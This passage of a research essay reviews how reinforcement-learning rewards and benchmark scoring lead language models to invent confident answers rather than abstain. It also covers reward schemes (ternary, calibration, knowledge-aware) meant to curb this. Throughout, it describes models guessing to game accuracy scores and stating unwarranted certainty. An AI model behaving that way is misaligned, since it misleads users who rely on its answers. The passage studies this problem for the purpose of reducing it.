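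The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, but it also answered more questions. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI said that o3 made "more claims overall" and that finding the cause would take more research. o3 seems to have been less cautious than o1 but no less knowledgeable. o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1, which OpenAI attributed to its smaller size.

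We cannot conclude from these figures that reinforcement learning was responsible, because OpenAI trained all three models with it on a large scale, and they also differ in size, data and much else. A news article, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), gives rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. Neither is a reasoning model, so the lowest rate of the five belongs to a reasoning model, o1. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test, and he doubted that the result deserved so many headlines. The two rows for o4-mini also differ, with its share of wrong answers falling by 12 points between April and August while its accuracy stayed the same. A change that large between two measurements of one model makes a gap of 17 points between two models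 weaker evidence than it appears.

For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists only SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. The August 2025 version got 46% right and 49% wrong, and the October version got 44% right and 52% wrong. The contrast is sharper between two smaller reasoning models in Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a listing of benchmark results. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. They got about equally many questions right, but gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half unanswered and o4-mini answered nearly all of them, so training a model to reason evidently does not force it to guess.

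Longer reasoning can change how willing a model is to answer, even when its weights stay the same. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied how long models reasoned before answering SimpleQA questions. When Grok-3 mini reasoned for longer, it stopped hallucinating on some questions, and in 93.1% of those cases it abstained rather than answering correctly. With gpt-oss-20b, longer reasoning produced new hallucinations, and 95.0% of them were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

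### What happens to confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in confidence when it tracked Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on DeepScaleR, the same problems that Shi and colleagues used. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the spread between its most and least confident answers shrank. The model became more accurate, but it also became more confident in its wrong answers.

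One result seems to contradict this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces figures for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with RLVR on questions that require combining several passages of text. The model's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on questions of the same type but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

The accuracy figures explain both changes. After training, the model was right on 63.0% of the first set and 53.9% of the second, so it was wrong on 37% and 46%. Those shares match the two calibration errors, as they would if the model claimed to be certain every time. The apparent improvement came entirely from getting more questions right. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

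### Studies in which error rates fell

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set. The results depended on how the models were trained. All four models trained with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and then reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The three models trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly did worse, and one of them, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, dropped from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Distilled models, which had only the supervised step, also lost accuracy on average.

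In the same month, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), by Li and Ng, reported that models hallucinated much more often after reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the disagreement as unresolved, because Li and Ng often saw the increase even in models that had first undergone supervised fine-tuning.

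Much of the disagreement stems from what each group measured. Yao and colleagues report accuracy and count everything except a correct answer as hallucination, so a model that stops abstaining and gets a few lucky guesses right appears to hallucinate less. By their measure, o3 would be an improvement on o1. Li and Ng count untruthful answers and false judgements, on tests that depend less on recalling obscure facts. One of these, TruthfulQA, is designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

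The comparisons by Yao and colleagues are also uneven. For Qwen3-32B, they compared one model with its reasoning switched on and off, which does not measure the effect of training. They compared R1 with the finished chat model V3 because running R1's starting point was too expensive. Some of the large losses may not involve knowledge, because the models trained by reinforcement learning alone tended to get stuck in repetitive loops or give a final answer that did not match their own reasoning.

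Turning on reasoning has mixed effects in newer models too. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what a supplied text contained from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about what would happen next in the situation the text described from 20.1% to 25.2%. Errors about uncertainty barely changed. Whether a study finds that reasoning reduces or increases hallucination can therefore depend on which of these abilities it tests.

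Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a binary reward can help, in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, with no reasoning allowed. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, even after they removed every test question that relied on a fact from the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data achieved much less.

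Training made the models more likely to give the right answer on the first attempt, but it did not teach them new facts. Before training, they could usually find the same answers within 256 attempts at each question. The most useful training questions were those the models had failed to answer correctly in all 128 attempts before training. These questions made up about 18% of the data and, used alone, produced about 83% of the full gain.

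These results complicate the worry that GRPO reinforces lucky guesses, because many of the rare correct answers seem to have come from knowledge that the model held but seldom expressed. Reinforcing those answers helped it recall other facts. But on SimpleQA, where the three models got only about 4–5% right before this training, none improved by as much as one percentage point.

Yang and colleagues did not report abstentions, so their results do not show whether wrong answers became rarer. The same training run can improve a model's recall and make it less cautious. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 16 points, but if the untrained model had abstained on more than 16% of the questions and the trained model on none, the trained model would also have given more wrong answers.

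### Experiments that vary the reward

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers must keep the model, data and algorithm fixed and change only the score. *TruthRL* (2025) scored abstentions −0.5, 0 or +0.5 in otherwise identical runs. Penalising abstention increased hallucination, and rewarding it made the model abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across several models and datasets, that adjusting the abstention reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. These experiments provide stronger evidence that the reward encourages guessing than any comparison of finished models can.

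The effect of reinforcement learning on fabrication also depends on whether the grader checks facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested several rewards with the same algorithm, GRPO. A binary reward based on checking responses against retrieved documents reduced hallucination more than any other method tested, and the models began to abstain when uncertain. A reward from a language model that judged general quality increased hallucination in long answers.

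## Rewards that pay a model for saying it does not know

A binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. The simplest fix is a ternary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 50%.

The earlier group of eight responses had two correct answers, five wrong answers and one abstention. With the new scores, the group's rewards have a mean of −3/8 = −0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.857.

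- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 + 0.375)/0.857 ≈ +1.60.
- The abstention has an advantage of (0 + 0.375)/0.857 ≈ +0.44.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (−1 + 0.375)/0.857 ≈ −0.73.

Under the binary reward, the abstention had an advantage of −0.58. With this reward, the update makes the abstention more likely, and the advantages of the seven attempted answers sum to −0.44. That is appropriate for a question the model gets right in only two of seven attempts. If five answers were correct and two were wrong, the abstention would have an advantage of −0.44.

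The ternary reward can also work on questions the model never gets right, where a binary reward has no effect. If seven of eight responses invent a birthday and the other says "I don't know", the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each invention −0.38. But if all eight invent a birthday, the rewards are equal again and the model learns nothing from the group, so training can reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains occasionally.

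Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran into this problem when they trained Granite, a 2-billion-parameter model, on open-ended maths problems. They prompted it to answer only if certain, but before training it abstained on 0.03% of problems. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After training, the model never abstained.

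### The price of fewer errors

A model can't tell perfectly which of its answers are wrong, so when it abstains more it also loses some right answers. The table shows how many right answers models lost in three studies. *TruthRL* trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions using retrieved documents, and averaged the results over four question sets. Mohamadi and colleagues used their method, Reinforced Hesitation, to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition maths, each with a different penalty. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and varied the reward for abstaining. The last column compares each row with the first row of the same study.

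| Study | Setting | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL* | Binary reward | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | – |
| | Ternary reward | 50% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | No penalty | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | – |
| | Penalty of 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.2 |
| | Penalty of 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 3.0 |
| Jha and colleagues | −0.5 for abstaining | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | – |
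| | 0 for abstaining | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 0.4 |
| | +0.3 for abstaining | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 0.4 |

Someone who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good should accept any figure below 1 in the last column, and the moderate settings are well below that. But raising the penalty from 1 to 10 in the maths experiment lost about seven further right answers for each further wrong answer avoided. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. The figures from Jha and colleagues come from a test set of around 100 questions, so differences of a few points there mean little.

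In the runs where *TruthRL* varied the reward for abstaining, higher rewards also lost more right answers for each wrong answer removed. On the question set used for training, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points.

How much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is taught to abstain depends on the baseline. To get Granite to abstain on maths, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on medical questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of them, and then applied the ternary reward. They report that this cut its wrong answers from 54% to 26% and its accuracy by about 10 points, compared with the untrained model, which got 46% right. The Granite model that went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning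 got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that model, the abstaining one had 31 points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer wrong ones.

An abstention can also be used as a signal to try another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem first to the model trained with the highest penalty, and passed it to the next most cautious model whenever the answer was "I don't know". With all five models in the chain, 90.0% of the final answers were right and 10.0% were wrong, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. The model trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong by itself, so the chain helped only a little.

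### When the model abstains on everything

Rewarding abstention too strongly teaches a model to abstain even on questions it could answer. If all eight responses in a group are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so training does not move the model back towards answering.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon abstained on every question. They traced this failure to early training, when most groups that mixed abstentions with other responses had wrong answers but no correct one. In such a group, an abstention always scores above the average and so has a positive advantage.

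Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive conditions for the collapse. Answering every question must lose points on average, which means the model's average chance of being right is below the confidence threshold. The model must also use shared parameters across questions, and abstaining must be an action it can choose during training. In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

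In one of their simulations, half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model's answers are right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 20% of the time on the hard ones. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = +0.45 on an easy question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But answering everything loses almost 1.5 points per question on average, so the first updates mostly lower the model's general tendency to answer, and it stops answering the easy questions too. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns +0.1 per question on average, and this collapse does not occur.

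Once the model has nearly stopped answering, training does little to make it start again. If it answers a question with probability a, the reward's effect on that choice is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% and about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Che and colleagues prove that the same factor also weakens the term that keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself, so that term does little to restore answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

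They confirmed the effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, where its first token had to be a choice between answering and abstaining. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer the same questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 100%, so penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and it started again only after more than 6,000.

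The condition on average accuracy fits the other studies fairly well. Granite got about 47% of the medical questions right. It abstained on 7% of them when Jha and colleagues set the threshold at 37.5%, on 78% at 50%, and on all of them at 65%. Llama 3.1 8B got 39% of Natural Questions right and 55% wrong before Gao and colleagues trained it. With retrieved documents, the same model got slightly more right than wrong on the *TruthRL* training set, and the same scores caused no collapse there.

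A model whose average accuracy is below the threshold can still recover from a collapse into abstention. In the logic puzzles of Mohamadi and colleagues, a model that always answered got about 84% right. Penalties of 10 and 20 set thresholds of 91% and 95%, both above that accuracy. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% of them by step 300.

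### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Che and colleagues fix the collapse by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer turns low-confidence answers into abstentions only when the model is in use. For this to work, the model must get the highest reward, on average, when it reports its true chance of being right. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

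Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already used such a rule in a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong answer earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

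p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The table shows this for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.51 | −0.09 | +0.27 |
| 60% | +0.84 | −0.36 | +0.36 |
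| 95% | +0.9975 | −0.9025 | +0.24 |
| 100% | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |

A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns an average reward of p², so more probable answers still earn more. An answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36, and one with a 30% chance averages 0.09. A guess at an unknown birthday earns almost nothing if the model admits it is guessing, and about −0.90 if it claims to be 95% sure.

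The reward needs both of its terms. Without the point for correctness, an honest 60% answer would average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. Replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, causes the same problem even with the point for correctness, because the honest 60% answer averages 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 and the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper rules, such as the squared gap, avoid this problem when the point for correctness is large enough.

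RLCR does little to encourage improvement on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10% adds 0.1 to the average reward under a binary scheme but only 0.01 under RLCR. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the confidence term, and gave it twice as much in their own experiments.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several passages, some of which they removed. The binary-reward run in the table is the one described earlier.

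| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus a separate model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the questions it trained for, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The separate model did nearly as well, but it requires training and running a second large model. Prompting the binary-reward model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

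RLCR's stated confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance gives 50%. This modest ability limits how many errors a developer can remove by discarding low-confidence answers. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their maths models with a model trained in the style of RLCR. The two approaches scored equally well when errors carried no penalty, but models trained for a particular penalty scored better when errors were heavily penalised.

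Che and colleagues' own version of the reward avoided the collapse on the same mixture of trivia questions. The share of questions that the small model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a linear probe, so the experiment does not show that the model would state the same confidence in words.

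### Following a threshold given in the prompt

An error can harm some users of a model more than others. Ideally, each user could set a confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, but models respond poorly to such instructions without special training. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Most abstained on less than 1% of questions, even where more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

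In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first put a random threshold t in each training prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t), so that the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. The model learned to abstain more often, but its behavior depended little on the value of t in the prompt.

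They then had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. To train it, they averaged the score over all possible thresholds. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, and the system keeps an answer only if the model's stated confidence q is at least the threshold t. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average score is 2qc − q², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, so it equals the average score an answer would get from a user whose threshold the model does not know.

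Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and measured how much abstaining improved its ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.806 for the small model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model only with itself and does not count the right answers a model withholds, so it does not show that the small model is more useful.

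He and colleagues found out why the direct approach had failed, and fixed the problem in October 2026 with a method called RLEC. The direct approach failed because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, a threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a mean reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. A threshold of 90% raises the penalty to 9, but it also raises the standard deviation to 4.5, so the advantages stay the same. The threshold affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups are rare.

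RLEC subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the abstentions in the two cases have advantages of +0.5 and +4.5. Very high thresholds would then dominate training, since a threshold of 99% implies a penalty of 99. RLEC therefore gradually scales down the rewards for high thresholds during training. This scaling does not change the best decision on each question.

Raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. When told to answer every question, the model was 57.4% accurate, close to the 58.2% of a model trained with a binary reward.

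He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using a score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones at every threshold. RLCR scored slightly higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), while RLEC was slightly ahead with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 against 0.236). RLEC allows finer control, because the RLCR model gave its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points.

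Dividing by the standard deviation may not be the only obstacle to training one model to respond to different penalties. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one maths model on prompts with varying penalties, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across their separately trained models. They used a version of GRPO without that division, at least for their logic puzzles. Scaling down the high-threshold rewards from the start of training also left a model trained by He and colleagues unable to tell thresholds apart, even without the division.

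### Using knowledge of the question

The methods described so far either score an abstention the same way on every question or leave it out of training. KARL, by Gao and colleagues, instead bases the reward for abstaining on whether the model seems to know the answer. Correct answers always earn +1 and wrong answers −1. An abstention earns −1 if any response in its group is correct, and +1 if none is.

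*TruthRL* had used a similar test, sampling 256 answers to each question before training and rewarding abstention if all were wrong. This did no better than the plain ternary reward, perhaps because the model's knowledge changed during training while the labels stayed fixed. KARL repeats the test in every group during training. Its training has two stages, and the first applies a binary reward to half of the questions so that the model does not learn to abstain too early. When Gao and colleagues used a binary reward for the whole first stage, abstention disappeared and never came back.

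On Natural Questions, KARL reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised its right answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. The baseline is again the untrained model. The same model trained with a binary reward got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. Compared with that model, KARL lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, which is still a good trade for most purposes.

KARL can also reward a lucky guess. In the group with two correct answers, five wrong answers and one abstention, it gives the same advantages as a binary reward, including −0.58 for the abstention. A model with only a 10% chance of answering correctly will get at least one correct answer in 57% of groups of eight attempts, and KARL scores those groups as if the model knew the answer.

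Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, require the model to explain what is wrong with a defective question. In one example, the model must find x² + y from a question that defines x but not y. On such a question the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it correctly explained what is missing. On an answerable question it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

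Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%. It also explained the problem correctly on 55.1% of those questions, up from 0.6%. Its abstention rate on answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Prompting alone achieved much of this improvement. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and gave a correct explanation on 44.4% of them.

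The trained model got 57.2% of the answerable questions right, up from 48.8%. Training without any unanswerable questions raised this to 67.5%, so learning to notice defects lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Abstain-R1 also doesn't discourage ordinary guessing. On an answerable question, an invented answer scores 0 and admitting ignorance scores −1, so a model that lacks the answer does better to invent one.

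### What the methods need

All of these methods need questions with reference answers. The table lists what else each requires.

| Method | Further requirements for training | How a user can make the model more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ternary reward | A checker that recognises abstentions | Switch to a model trained with a higher penalty |
| RLCR and the method of Wu and colleagues | A confidence figure in every output | Raise the cut-off for that figure |
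| RLEC | Varied thresholds in the prompts and a modified GRPO | Raise the threshold in the prompt |
| KARL | Several attempts at each question and two stages of training | No setting for this |
| Abstain-R1 | Labels for unanswerable questions, reference explanations of what is missing, and a model to compare explanations | No setting for this |

The fixed ternary reward is the easiest change to make, since a developer can add it to an existing RLVR system by rewriting a few lines of the scoring program. Abstain-R1 is the most demanding because it used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the reference explanations and the examples for an initial round of fine-tuning.

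### New subjects and long answers

People mostly ask questions for which no developer has prepared a reference answer, so these methods are useful only if their effect carries over to new material, and some of it does. Training Llama with KARL on Natural Questions alone cut its wrong answers on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5% and raised its accuracy slightly. The plain ternary reward carried over less well, since it reduced wrong answers to 4.0% in the same test but also reduced right answers from 55.8% to 39.0%.

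Accurate confidence carries over to new kinds of questions less reliably than a general tendency to abstain. A model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other datasets. The second figure is about half the untrained model's error, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often still high in absolute terms. On new subjects, the model also gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

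Obscure facts are the hardest case. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the 4-billion-parameter RLEC model got only 4.75% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it often did, but it was barely better than chance at choosing questions it could answer correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with about 41 for a model choosing at random.

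Wu and colleagues report that their small model, trained only on maths, had a calibration error on the original SimpleQA similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This does not show that the model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong can achieve a low calibration error by always stating a low confidence.

Long answers raise a different problem, because these rewards mostly score a response as a whole. Suppose a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. All 20 are true only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong, a ternary reward with a penalty of 1 gives the biography −0.28 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. The model would learn to withhold a biography in which, on average, 19 of the 20 claims are true. Gao and colleagues acknowledge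 that KARL's three categories of right, wrong and abstaining do not suit long answers well.

Wu and colleagues extended their method to single claims. Their model writes out a solution in steps and marks the ones it is unsure of. It learns to do this from whether the final answer was right, without labels for the steps. On BeyondAIME, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong rose by 0.183, against 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withholding whole answers raised it by much more, 0.806. The approach also relies on the fact that a false step in maths usually spoils the final answer. An invented date in a biography need not affect the rest of the text, so the reward can discourage it only if the grader checks that date.

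## Benchmark scores and the choice of which models to release

A developer could train with any of these rewards and still release a model that guesses. Companies usually build several versions of a model, varying the data, methods and length of training, and compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The benchmark scores help decide which version the company keeps, even though they aren't used as a reward during training.

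Suppose two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) can both correctly answer 500 of 1,000 test questions, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. The first checkpoint abstains on the other 500, so it gets 500 right and none wrong. The second guesses, and gets about 550 right and 450 wrong. A developer who compares accuracy keeps the second. If the developer then compares two training datasets, one that teaches the model to abstain will also look worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores whenever they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Because developers can only select among versions that already exist, selection is a cruder influence than a reward, but it also affects choices about pretraining, where no reward applies.

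On SimpleQA, o4-mini had higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a prompt stating that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and scored higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%.

### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations featured on four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know":

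- MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without that option.
- Omni-MATH, the hardest part of MATH, and Humanity's Last Exam compare the model's answer with a key.
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, two collections of reasoning problems, count only correct answers.
- SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software, and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair.
- IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as a ban on commas, so the question of abstaining hardly arises.

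The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, a reply that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" can therefore score lower than a fabrication, even when the grader notices the fabrication.

The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their prominence. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection, which includes a bias test where the correct answer is often that the text doesn't contain enough information. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, though accuracy is its main measure. Still, developers advertise their scores on the prominent benchmarks. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published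 results on all three.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a different scoring rule would make a method for reducing hallucination look worthwhile. They used the four models described earlier and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In their method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. This catches many fabrications because a model that invents an answer often invents a different one the next time. For example, when OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

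The researchers scored each model with and without this method, first on the plain questions and then with the scoring rule written into every question, which they call an open rubric. The rule gave credit for abstaining, in amounts equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. Each cell below shows the average score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
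|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who goes by accuracy would reject it. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so we can calculate the share of wrong answers from the first two columns. For Grok 4, wrong answers fell from about 47% to 15%, and right answers from 49% to 36%. It lost 0.4 right answers for each wrong one avoided, a ratio similar to that for the moderate settings of the ternary reward.

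When the question stated the scoring rule, the method raised every score, including accuracy. The accuracy result is partly due to the design. A model gains nothing by abstaining under a rule that rewards only right answers, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Without abstentions, the method was unlikely to lower accuracy.

The second column shows that a penalty can make the method look worthwhile even if the question does not mention the penalty. Stating the rule also lets models adapt to it. Without the method, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the question mentioned the penalty, about as much as it gained from the method when the rule was unstated. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question stated that only right answers counted, so the ordinary test had understated what it could answer.

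At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores without the agreement check, even though they abstained more as the penalty rose. The average score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the penalty times the share answered wrongly. A model that gets 40% of questions right, gets 20% wrong and abstains on the rest scores 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.20 at a penalty of 1, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20 at a penalty of 3, and 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.40 at a penalty of 9. Two thirds of its answers are right, which is above the 50% needed to break even at a penalty of 1 but below the 75% and 90% needed at penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining on everything would score 0. A model could do better than that by giving only the answers most likely to be right, and the agreement check is a crude way of finding them. It raised all four models' scores at both penalties.

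The experiment shows which version of a model each score would favour, but it includes no data on which version developers choose to release. A developer might also reject this method because it calls the model three times for every question.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing, and want the main benchmarks to change. One hallucination test has since become part of a headline score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The current version has 3,000 questions on business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

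- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Abstaining costs nothing, so the confidence threshold is 50%.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and abstentions.

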